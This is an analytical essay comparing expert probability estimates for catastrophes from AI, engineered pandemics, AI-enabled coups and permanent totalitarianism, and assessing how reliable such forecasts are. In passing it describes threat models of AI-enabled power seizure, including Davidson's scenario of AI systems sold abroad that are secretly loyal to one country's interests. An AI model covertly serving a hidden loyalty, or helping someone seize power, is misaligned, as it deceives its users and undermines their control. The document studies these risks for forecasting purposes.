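MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risk categories have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Even with mitigations, none of the 24 falls below 5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The researchers warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts about them jointly. The list includes false information and governance failure alongside weapons, which suggests that the study's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than the word implies.

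The financial threshold is probably one reason. The researchers raised it from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The new threshold may still have been too low for some categories. One expert on cyberattacks wrote that those involving AI already cost far more than the "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year. The definitions don't include that number, but $20 billion a year for five years is $100 billion. The expert seems to have added up all the losses over the period instead of looking for one enormous event, which the question's wording allows. On that reading, a catastrophe from cyberattacks is close to certain and could consist of thousands of ordinary thefts.

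The answer format may have raised the estimates too. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. That is about what the panel gave for both weapons and power centralisation. The study also reports averages, which a few very high answers can raise. One expert gave a 40% chance of catastrophe from governance failure.

The choice of panelists could matter as well, because people who specialise in a risk tend to be more worried about it than others, and here only specialists rated each risk. The researchers mention this possibility. The published results can't show how much of the 18-out-of-24 finding comes from the panel and how much from the threshold, but the cyberattack comment shows that the threshold mattered for at least one person.

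Press coverage made the figures sound more like forecasts of mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions". Three days earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had cited the study in a story about bioweapons, giving a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from weapons. That story did mention the $100 billion threshold. But neither 12% is an estimate for biological weapons, and "another" suggests the two figures can be added, although they overlap.

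The study's probabilities also don't show how much of the risk AI adds. In a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Peter Slattery's forum post announcing the study, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may just have become associated with dangers that already existed. A cyberattack in 2029 will almost certainly involve AI, just as it will involve electricity, but this doesn't show that AI made it more likely. Readers can't answer Grilo's question by comparing the study's two scenarios, because both assume that AI keeps developing.

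### Forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has a better way to approach that question through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel had 339 experts when the institute described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, forecasters considered a slow scenario for AI progress by 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

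The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The difference between the columns comes much closer to measuring the risk that AI adds than anything in the MIT study does. But it measures the effect of faster progress, which could happen with open or closed models.

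The institute's summary gives no separate figure for biological harm, but the table implies an upper limit. A forecaster's probability for an AI-caused pandemic of this size can't be higher than their probability for all AI-caused catastrophes of this size, so the experts' median for such a pandemic by 2050 can be at most 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. This assumes that forecasters would count an attack by people who had help from AI as AI-caused. If they would not, the only limit is their estimate for catastrophes of any cause, which is 15% by 2100 with rapid progress.

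Forecasters disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI, as Grilo's comment would suggest. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI would remain large. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

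National-security professionals seem to lean towards the rapid column. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them with the Forecasting Research Institute's help. Its report, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, found that most expect systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years. This view concerns timing, and it bears on the chance of a catastrophe only when combined with forecasts like LEAP's.

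### The 62% figure

In LEAP, which also covers much smaller disasters, the median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters give 70% and the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of an engineered catastrophe well below the specialists' estimate, so their tendency to give lower estimates for extreme disasters evidently doesn't extend to smaller ones.

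A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people. Forecasters most often expected the event to be a failure that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. Military AI systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. The 62% is therefore mostly a forecast of accidents and hacking, and someone could accept it and still think an engineered pandemic extremely unlikely.

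The LEAP forecast is more useful as a check on the MIT figures. Both LEAP groups give a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, happens by 2031. The experts put the probability by 2050 at 62%, and 25% of that is about 16%. The MIT panel gave 21% for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a slightly shorter period and with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. LEAP's figure should be the larger of the two, because its death threshold is far lower and its event can have any AI-related cause.

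Both studies use the same financial threshold, so money alone can't explain the difference unless the MIT experts added up many small losses. The MIT definition also includes intangible harms such as the loss of privacy, and the MIT figure is an average, while LEAP uses medians. These are reasons to treat the MIT percentages as a sign of how worried its experts are, and to be wary of using them as probabilities of mass death.

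### Democracies that become authoritarian

LEAP also asked about authoritarian government. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect that number to stay about the same until 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

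This is a very high figure for two large democracies within 14 years. Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. The threshold is also fairly strict. The company's index places "hybrid regimes" between democracies and authoritarian states, so a country could lose much of its freedom without counting as authoritarian.

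However, the question doesn't measure permanence. A country that became authoritarian in 2038 and held free elections in 2045 would still count, because it was authoritarian in 2040. The institute's summary also gives no probability for the same change under slow progress, so readers can't tell how much of the 25% is due to AI and how much to ordinary politics.

The same experts, assuming the same rapid progress, gave 25% for two more authoritarian powers by 2040 and 5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. The first event is a change of government in two countries, which later voters or protesters might reverse, while the second is the death of more than 800 million people from any cause involving AI. The estimates therefore don't show that the experts consider political disaster five times as likely as biological disaster. A fair comparison would need a similarly severe political event,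 such as a dictatorship over most of the world that nobody could remove.

### Why concern is not probability

The survey of AI researchers came closer to covering both dangers, but respondents rated how much concern each scenario deserved, not how likely it was. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and Grace and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Of the respondents, 73% said that AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

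The tie doesn't mean that they thought the two equally likely, because concern also depends on how bad an outcome would be and perhaps on whether anyone is dealing with it. A researcher could give the same answer for both, being extremely concerned about engineered viruses because a 1% chance of a plague is intolerable, and about authoritarian control because it is already happening.

The spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, worried the most researchers (86%). It probably came first because deepfakes were already common in 2023, since few people would say they are worse than a plague. In the MIT study, concern and expected harm also differed within a single panel, whose experts ranked overreliance on AI eighth among their top concerns but only twentieth for severity.

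The 73% is also a share of people, so it gives little information about how strongly they felt. The totals would be equal even if everyone concerned about viruses chose "extreme" and everyone concerned about authoritarian rulers chose "substantial".

### Will the strongest AI stay in a few hands?

Both dangers depend on who will be able to develop the most advanced AI, and experts disagree about this too. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 experts who will have this ability in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that 46% expect it to remain with a few actors and 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. These are the shares of experts who lean each way, so neither is the probability of a monopoly.

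The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that only 10% of the experts gave a score between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale. The council thinks the split probably reflects incompatible views of how AI will develop. One camp expects scaling laws to hold, meaning that AI keeps improving predictably as developers use more computing power and data.

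Someone in the first camp has more reason to fear a seizure of power, and someone in the second has more reason to fear misuse by a small group. A panel with equal numbers of each could rate the two dangers about the same on average even if almost none of its members did. The MIT averages are consistent with such a split, but the published results don't show that there was one.

The council's question covers the ability to develop advanced models, not the ability to use them. If one of three leading developers published its weights, the first camp would be right about who could build the strongest AI, but thousands of other groups could run it.

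## Can the estimates be put on one scale?

The estimates can be converted to a common period, but they still describe different events. Over 30 years, the estimated probability is roughly 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States and 9% for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Estimates for disasters from which humanity never recovers are much lower and depend mostly on who made them. Linking the two groups requires estimates of how often a large epidemic would end civilisation and how often a coup would lead to a permanent global regime, and very few people have published these.

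### What differs from one estimate to the next

Convergence Analysis' *Database of existential risk estimates* announced Aird's database. One reader of the post wished that forecasters would make comparable predictions. Aird agreed but replied that it is not even clear what many predictions refer to, and that he would tackle that problem first. Seven differences make it hard to compare estimates for pandemics with estimates for political disasters.

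Estimates that sound alike may cover different events. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post on the 2022 tournament, Williams compares Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics with the 1% that the tournament's biological-risk specialists gave. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, and the specialists were estimating extinction. Hadshar, in a similar post on the tournament's AI forecasts, calls Ord's definition strictly broader.

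The severity threshold can matter far more. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction by then. Both estimates cover the same cause and period and come from largely the same forecasters, but the first is 400 times the second.

The estimates also cover different periods. Caplan's 5% for permanent totalitarianism is about 17 times the 80,000 Hours estimate of 0.3%, but his figure covers a thousand years and theirs about a hundred. Converting Caplan's figure to a per-century estimate removes most of the gap.

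Estimates that look similar can differ in how much territory the regime must control. David Althaus, who studies the dangers of malevolent and fanatical leaders, responded to an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile, which put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus agrees that control of the whole world is very unlikely. But he gives perhaps more than 1%, at least 300 times the profile's figure, to a totalitarian or fanatical regime controlling a significant part of humanity's future and causing immense suffering there. He points out that autocracies often cooperate with one another and produce roughly 20% to 25% of the world's economic output. If they never reform and keep that share, they will control a similar share of the future without conquering anyone.

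The estimates differ in how long a regime must last to count, whatever its size. Davidson's 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States would include a regime that fell after two years, while Caplan's 5% covers only regimes that last at least a thousand years.

Some estimates hold only under stated conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's 1.25% a year for a large epidemic assumes that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Davidson's 10% for a coup is his overall guess and already includes his doubts about AI progress. Over 30 years, 1.25% a year compounds to 31%, so a comparison that ignored the condition would make the epidemic look three times as likely as the coup. Anyone who doubts that AI will give half of non-experts this ability would have a lower overall estimate for the epidemic.

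Finally, the estimates differ in whether they account for what society will do about the danger. Ord's do, and he writes in *The precipice* that his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares humanity's situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which will probably be removed in time, leaving his total existential risk of 1 in 6. MIT's 21% for a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks assumes that nobody takes new measures. The 80,000 Hours estimate accounts for resistance, so it is more comparable to Ord's in this respect. The tournament asked for overall forecasts, so, as Williams notes, each participant had to guess which policies governments would adopt.

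### Converting to a common period

Only the difference in period has a standard correction. Let p be the probability of an event in any one year. The chance of getting through a year without the event is 1 − p. If the risk is the same every year, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

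P over T years = 1 − (1 − p)^T

The Forecasting Research Institute's baseline of 0.3% a year compounds to about 9% over 30 years (1 − 0.997^30) and about 26% over a century (1 − 0.997^100). Multiplying 0.3% by 100 would give 30%, which is too high. At that rate, 100 centuries would have 30 epidemics on average, but only about 26 of those centuries would have any, because some would have more than one.

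An estimate P that covers T years converts to a century in much the same way:

P over a century = 1 − (1 − P)^(100/T)

Caplan's 5% over 1,000 years becomes 1 − 0.95^0.1, or about 0.5%. Davidson's 10% over 30 years becomes 1 − 0.9^3.33, or about 30%.

Aird's database applies this method to estimates of the total risk to humanity. For instance, the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more, which converts to about 7% a century. The database does not convert its separate estimates for pandemics.

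The tournament offers a rough check on the 9%, because its participants directly forecast how many biological attacks would kill more than 100,000 people over the 28 years to 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by other groups, or about 0.19 altogether, while the specialists' medians were both zero. A constant 0.3% a year implies an average of about 0.08 epidemics over the same period, which lies between the superforecasters' and the specialists' totals. The comparison is loose because the 0.3% also includes laboratory accidents.

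### Why the risk is unlikely to stay constant

Assuming a constant risk is reasonable for something like an asteroid impact, much less reasonable for a danger from new technology, and least reasonable for a one-time transition to advanced AI.

Davidson said on The Cognitive Revolution that he thinks countries will pass through a period of danger from AI-enabled coups. Once AI systems do most of the work of the economy, the government and the army, their designers could make them preserve the balance of power. A coup that most people opposed might then become impossible, although voters could still choose to end their own democracy. If Davidson is right and that point comes within 30 years, the risk over a century is not much more than 10%, rather than the converted figure of 30%.

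A country that had permanently lost its democracy could not lose it again, so a long period of exposure isn't the right model for that outcome either.

The tournament's superforecasters expected the yearly risk from AI to be much higher after 2030 than before. Hadshar lists their median forecasts for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. For nuclear weapons, they gave 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, a fairly steady risk of 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points a year until 2050 and about 0.04 afterwards. For AI, they gave 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. Extending the 2030 forecast at a constant yearly risk would give about 0.1% by 2100, roughly a twentieth of their actual forecast. They made these forecasts in 2022, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so they might now expect the rise to come sooner.

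Caplan's estimate has a similar problem, because he did not say how the 5% is spread over the thousand years. The figure for this century could be anywhere from zero, if all of the risk falls later, to 5%, if all of it falls in this century. The converted 0.5% is an average over ten centuries, not Caplan's estimate for this one.

Epidemics can recur, so the formula fits them somewhat better. But the 0.3% was a forecast for 2028 alone, and the experts who made it expected the risk to change with AI. They put it at 1.5% a year if AI matched a top team of virologists, which would make the chance over 30 years 36%. Parry and colleagues reported 0.2% after the novice trial, which would make it 6%. Better vaccines or stricter screening of DNA orders could also lower the risk after a dangerous decade, and a single annual rate would not describe that change.

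### The main estimates side by side

The table converts nine estimates on the assumption of constant risk, so the converted figures deserve less trust than the originals.

| Source and year | Event | Original figure | Over 30 years | Over a century | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 over 100 years | 1% | 3.3% | Yes |
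| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction from the biggest engineered pandemic | 2% by 2100 | 0.7% | 2.2% | Yes |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% by 2100 | 0.4% | 1.3% | Almost certainly |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% by 2100 | 0.004% | 0.013% | Almost certainly |
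| Fodor, 2020 | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | 0.0002% over 100 years | 0.00006% | 0.0002% | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year | 9% | 26% | No |
| Caplan, 2008 | World totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | 5% over 1,000 years | 0.15% | 0.5% | For 1,000 years or more |
| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | Stable totalitarianism | 0.3% over about a century | 0.09% | 0.3% | Yes |
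| Davidson, 2025 | AI-enabled coup in the United States | 10% over 30 years | 10% | 30% | Not necessarily |

MIT's estimates are missing because converting them gives nonsensical results. At a constant rate, an 18% chance over five years of a catastrophe from power centralisation would become a 98% chance over a century.

Which danger ranks higher depends on which estimates are compared. Among the estimates for permanent disasters, Ord's 3.3% for an engineered pandemic is about ten times the 0.3% from 80,000 Hours for stable totalitarianism. With the earlier 80,000 Hours figure of 1 in 30,000, the pandemic would be 1,000 times as likely. But if the superforecasters' 0.013% replaces Ord's figure, stable totalitarianism is more than 20 times as likely as the pandemic. Caplan's 0.5% lies between the tournament specialists' estimate for extinction and the superforecasters'.

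Among disasters that need not be permanent, the coup and the epidemic are almost equally likely over 30 years, but this is partly a coincidence of how they are defined. The epidemic could start anywhere, while the coup has to happen in the United States. An AI-enabled coup in any country must be at least as likely, and is probably much likelier. The threshold of 100,000 deaths is also low for a worldwide disaster. COVID-19 killed many times that number, and few people would regard an epidemic of 100,000 deaths as comparable to the fall of American democracy.

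The most misleading comparisons quote the numbers correctly but compare a permanent political disaster with a temporary biological one, or the reverse. Someone who wants to play down political dangers can compare the 26% for a large epidemic with the 0.3% for stable totalitarianism and conclude that biology is over 80 times as threatening. Someone who wants to play down biological dangers can compare Davidson's 10% with the 1% that Ord's estimate implies for the same 30 years and make the coup look ten times as likely as the pandemic.

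### How many epidemics would become existential?

To convert the probability of a temporary disaster into the probability of a permanent one, we also need to estimate the share of such disasters from which humanity would never recover. Ord has done this for nuclear war. According to Aird's database, he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. Multiplying these gives his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The database has a sheet for conditional estimates like the 2%, but the sheet has no entries under its biological risk heading.

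A few other published figures come close. On Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, 166 forecasters give a 7% chance that a global biological catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The series defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. Even a 95% loss would leave about 400 million people, so the 7% still has to be multiplied by the chance that the survivors never rebuild. The tournament specialists' medians imply that about one in three catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' medians imply about one in eighty. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's guess for pandemics from laboratory research was 1 in 10,000.

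None of these figures directly estimates the share of epidemics with 100,000 deaths that would become existential catastrophes, but dividing one estimate by another gives a rough idea. At 0.3% a year, a century would have an average of 0.3 such epidemics. If Ord's 1 in 30 is also right, about one in nine of them would have to be existential. The tournament specialists' estimate for extinction implies about one in 23, the superforecasters' about one in 2,300, and Fodor's one in 150,000. These calculations combine answers from people who never discussed each other's questions, so they show how wide the disagreement is but do not settle it.

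An average share may also mislead, because the pandemics that could end civilisation may differ in kind from the rest. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. In the worst case, they would persist in soil and dust and infect anyone who went outside unprotected. The post also describes indirect routes, such as a virus that kills so many people that the survivors can't rebuild an industrial civilisation. If most of the existential risk comes from cases like these, an increase in ordinary outbreaks, for instance from laboratory accidents, could raise the 0.3% a great deal but hardly affect the risk of extinction.

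### How many coups would become permanent and worldwide?

For coups, the closest published figure is from 80,000 Hours, which gives an attempt at permanent rule a 5% chance of success. The earlier version gave a similar step, a totalitarian state with a decisive lead in AI being able to make its rule permanent, a 1% chance. Multiplying Davidson's 10% by that 5% gives 0.5% over 30 years.

The 5% does not quite fit Davidson's event, however. It covers attempts that fail at the outset, whereas Davidson's 10% counts only successful coups. A group that already controls the United States has overcome some of the obstacles, which is a reason to use a higher share. But the 5% also assumes that technology has made permanent rule possible and that somebody wants it, and neither has to be true of every coup. For example, a president who seized power with the help of AI surveillance might want only another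 ten years in office.

A regime can also be permanent without being worldwide. In one scenario that Davidson described on The Cognitive Revolution, the United States gets through the dangerous period as a democracy, while Xi Jinping uses powerful AI to make his control of China unbreakable. China remains a dictatorship indefinitely, which Davidson calls a permanent loss for the world, although most people live outside China. In another, a United States far ahead of its rivals extends its control abroad, perhaps by selling India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests, or by conquest. Davidson thinks the outcome depends on the size of the American lead and how the country chooses to use it. He gave no probability for these scenarios.

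If Davidson's 10% is right and nearly all the danger of a coup this century falls within the next 30 years, about a third of American coups would have to become permanent and worldwide to pose as great an existential risk this century as Ord gives engineered pandemics. The share would have to be about one in eight to match the tournament specialists' 1.3%, and about one in 800 to match the superforecasters' 0.013%.

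## How reliable are the estimates?

No one knows whether the long-range estimates are accurate. The forecasters' records on other questions are little help in choosing between them, because accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament had no clear connection with views about existential risk. Estimates for epidemics still deserve more trust than estimates for permanent dystopia, because they can be partly checked against past outbreaks and experiments.

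### The tournament's short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

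Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such formulas predict both well. The scores are therefore limited evidence of how well people forecast disasters, since a formula that always predicts "no attack" scores well until an attack happens.

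Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

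The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI too, but there they were right. The biologists' 1% for extinction by an engineered pathogen could turn out to be more accurate than the superforecasters' estimate, as with AI, or less accurate, as with climate technology.

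The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their views on risks up to 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The scores are therefore no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.01% for extinction by an engineered pathogen to the specialists' 1%, or the reverse. With only 38 questions, though, the institute could have missed a real connection. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

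### Forecasts of AI progress

Most people have continued to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd also underestimated it, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI models had reached 94% by September.

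Forecasts over shorter periods look more accurate. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low for a test of simple computer use. These forecasters were often close, but their larger errors were in the same direction as the ones Todd found.

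An estimate of danger that assumed slow AI progress is probably too low for the next few years. An estimate for 2100 may change much less, since a technology that arrives five years early adds only five years of exposure over several decades. Faster progress also doesn't translate directly into danger. AI matched virologists on a test years earlier than forecasters predicted, but it helped novices in a laboratory less than they expected.

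### Why a good record says little about rare disasters

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use a thought experiment to explain why forecasters' track records are a poor guide to the reliability of such estimates. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event whose true probability is one in a million. If they answer different questions, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first will have the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

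A fairer comparison would give both forecasters the same questions. Most of the luck would then cancel out, and far fewer questions would be needed, about 100,000 under the logarithmic rule. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A test could therefore detect overestimates of rare events, but 38 questions on mixed subjects are far too few. A forecaster who passed the test on rare storms or bankruptcies might still be badly wrong about extinction.

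Scoring rules can also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of the two, about 0.5%. A reader would think the forecaster believes the risk is substantial, although the forecaster sees an even chance that it is almost nil.

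*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reports that superforecasters' success fell significantly when they had to look more than 12 months ahead. To avoid waiting for outcomes, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real cases, such as forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for AI and extinction. In a second tournament, for example, participants could base their guesses on the published medians of the first.

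### How a question can change the answer

Researchers have shifted the public's estimates of the risk of human extinction by orders of magnitude just by changing the answer format or giving examples of other rare events for comparison. This suggests that many people have no definite number in mind. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely and has to answer in whole percentages may write 1%, the smallest answer above zero. The same person, with the same belief, might complete the phrase "1 in ..." with 10 million, which is an estimate 100,000 times smaller.

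Experts can face the same problem. An expert on the MIT panel who answered in whole percentages and thought a catastrophe less than 1% likely had to choose between 0% and 1%.

The interviewer can also affect experts' answers. Beard and colleagues describe interviews in which the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts disputed that this could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had the experts imagine what properties it would need. They then reached a reasonable consensus. Only one still called the event impossible, now arguing that public-health responses would always be sufficient.

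Manheim's questions may have helped the experts think beyond their initial reaction, or may have led them towards the answer he expected. The experts also refused to let him quote them because they thought even discussing such events could damage their reputations. A survey that relies on volunteers may miss people like them.

### Anchors, borrowed opinions and worried respondents

People who can't calculate a probability often start from one they have already heard, which psychologists call anchoring. In his post for Convergence Analysis, Aird says he would bet that most of his readers had seen figures from the 2008 conference survey, which he believes influenced his own change of career. He worries about information cascades, in which people adopt an earlier estimate and others then treat their agreement as new evidence.

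The survey was small for such an influential source. Its original report doesn't give the number of participants, but Aird notes that the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review lists 13. If that is right, the well-known 2% estimate for extinction by an engineered pandemic is the median answer from at most 13 people.

Aird expected Ord's figures to become the next anchor for other people's estimates. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he writes that just learning Ord's views moved his own considerably towards them. That was sensible, since Ord had thought about the subject for much longer, but a survey that included both men would count part of Ord's opinion twice. Aird therefore asks people to publish their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's views.

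Many estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, as Aird warns, and a standard formula shows how much this could matter. If n estimates are equally uncertain and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ten estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, together they are only as informative as about 1.8 independent estimates. The true correlation among people who estimate existential risk is unknown, so this example only illustrates the problem and can't be used to correct the estimates.

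Averaging can't remove a bias that all the estimators share. Aird notes that estimators tend to be people who already worry about existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about AI researchers, many of whom chose the field because they believed AI would change the world. They add that the forecasting community overlaps strongly with the effective altruism community, which is concerned about existential risk. This is a good reason to suspect that the averages are too high, but it doesn't show by how much. The tournament's superforecasters also belonged to the forecasting community, but they put the probability of extinction by an engineered pathogen at only 0.01%.

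### What the methods review recommends

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of their sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument. They rated each method on how well it uses evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easy it is for a small research group to use, and how useful its results are for policy and communication. These are their ratings for the methods behind most of the estimates for pandemics and dystopia:

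| Method | Use of evidence | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Surveys that pool opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting forecasters by past accuracy | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured panels, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

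The ratings are themselves informal judgements, but simple models score no better than surveys on any measure except ease of use. Beard and colleagues give a good reason for this. Two groups of scientists used the same model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from research on modified influenza. The model multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. The two groups' answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The estimates by Ord and Fodor, who relied on judgement, differ by a factor of only about 17,000.

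The reviewers recommend wider use of structured panels, either Delphi studies or a newer method called IDEA. In IDEA, participants argue directly before submitting final estimates in private, and they don't have to agree. The reviewers also want researchers to state their confidence in a probability separately from the probability, as the UN's climate panel does. This would be a clear improvement on bare percentages, because readers could distinguish a 1% estimate based on very little evidence from one based on a thousand similar cases.

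MIT's Delphi study followed part of this advice, but its experts had to judge a "catastrophe" that could mean anything from $100 billion in losses to the end of democracy, and more rounds can't fix a question that broad. Agreement within a panel also doesn't prove accuracy, since some participants may move towards the group to avoid standing out.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the reviewers and argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI at all. They don't object to such forecasts as research or for private decisions. But they argue that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and restrictions on open AI models are one of their examples. They think a forecaster could convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI. Their argument is about extinction, but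 the same tests apply to estimates for pandemics and dystopia, with mixed results.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different comparison group might change the answer by 20%. Extinction caused by AI has no such group. As titotal points out, AI has killed too few people to fit a good trend, and a trend based on today's systems would be a poor guide to future ones. The long record of epidemics supports estimates for outbreaks of a familiar size but is much less helpful as the death toll approaches the whole of humanity. Coups also have a record, but past coups depended on human supporters, and AI may remove that need. There are no past cases of a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

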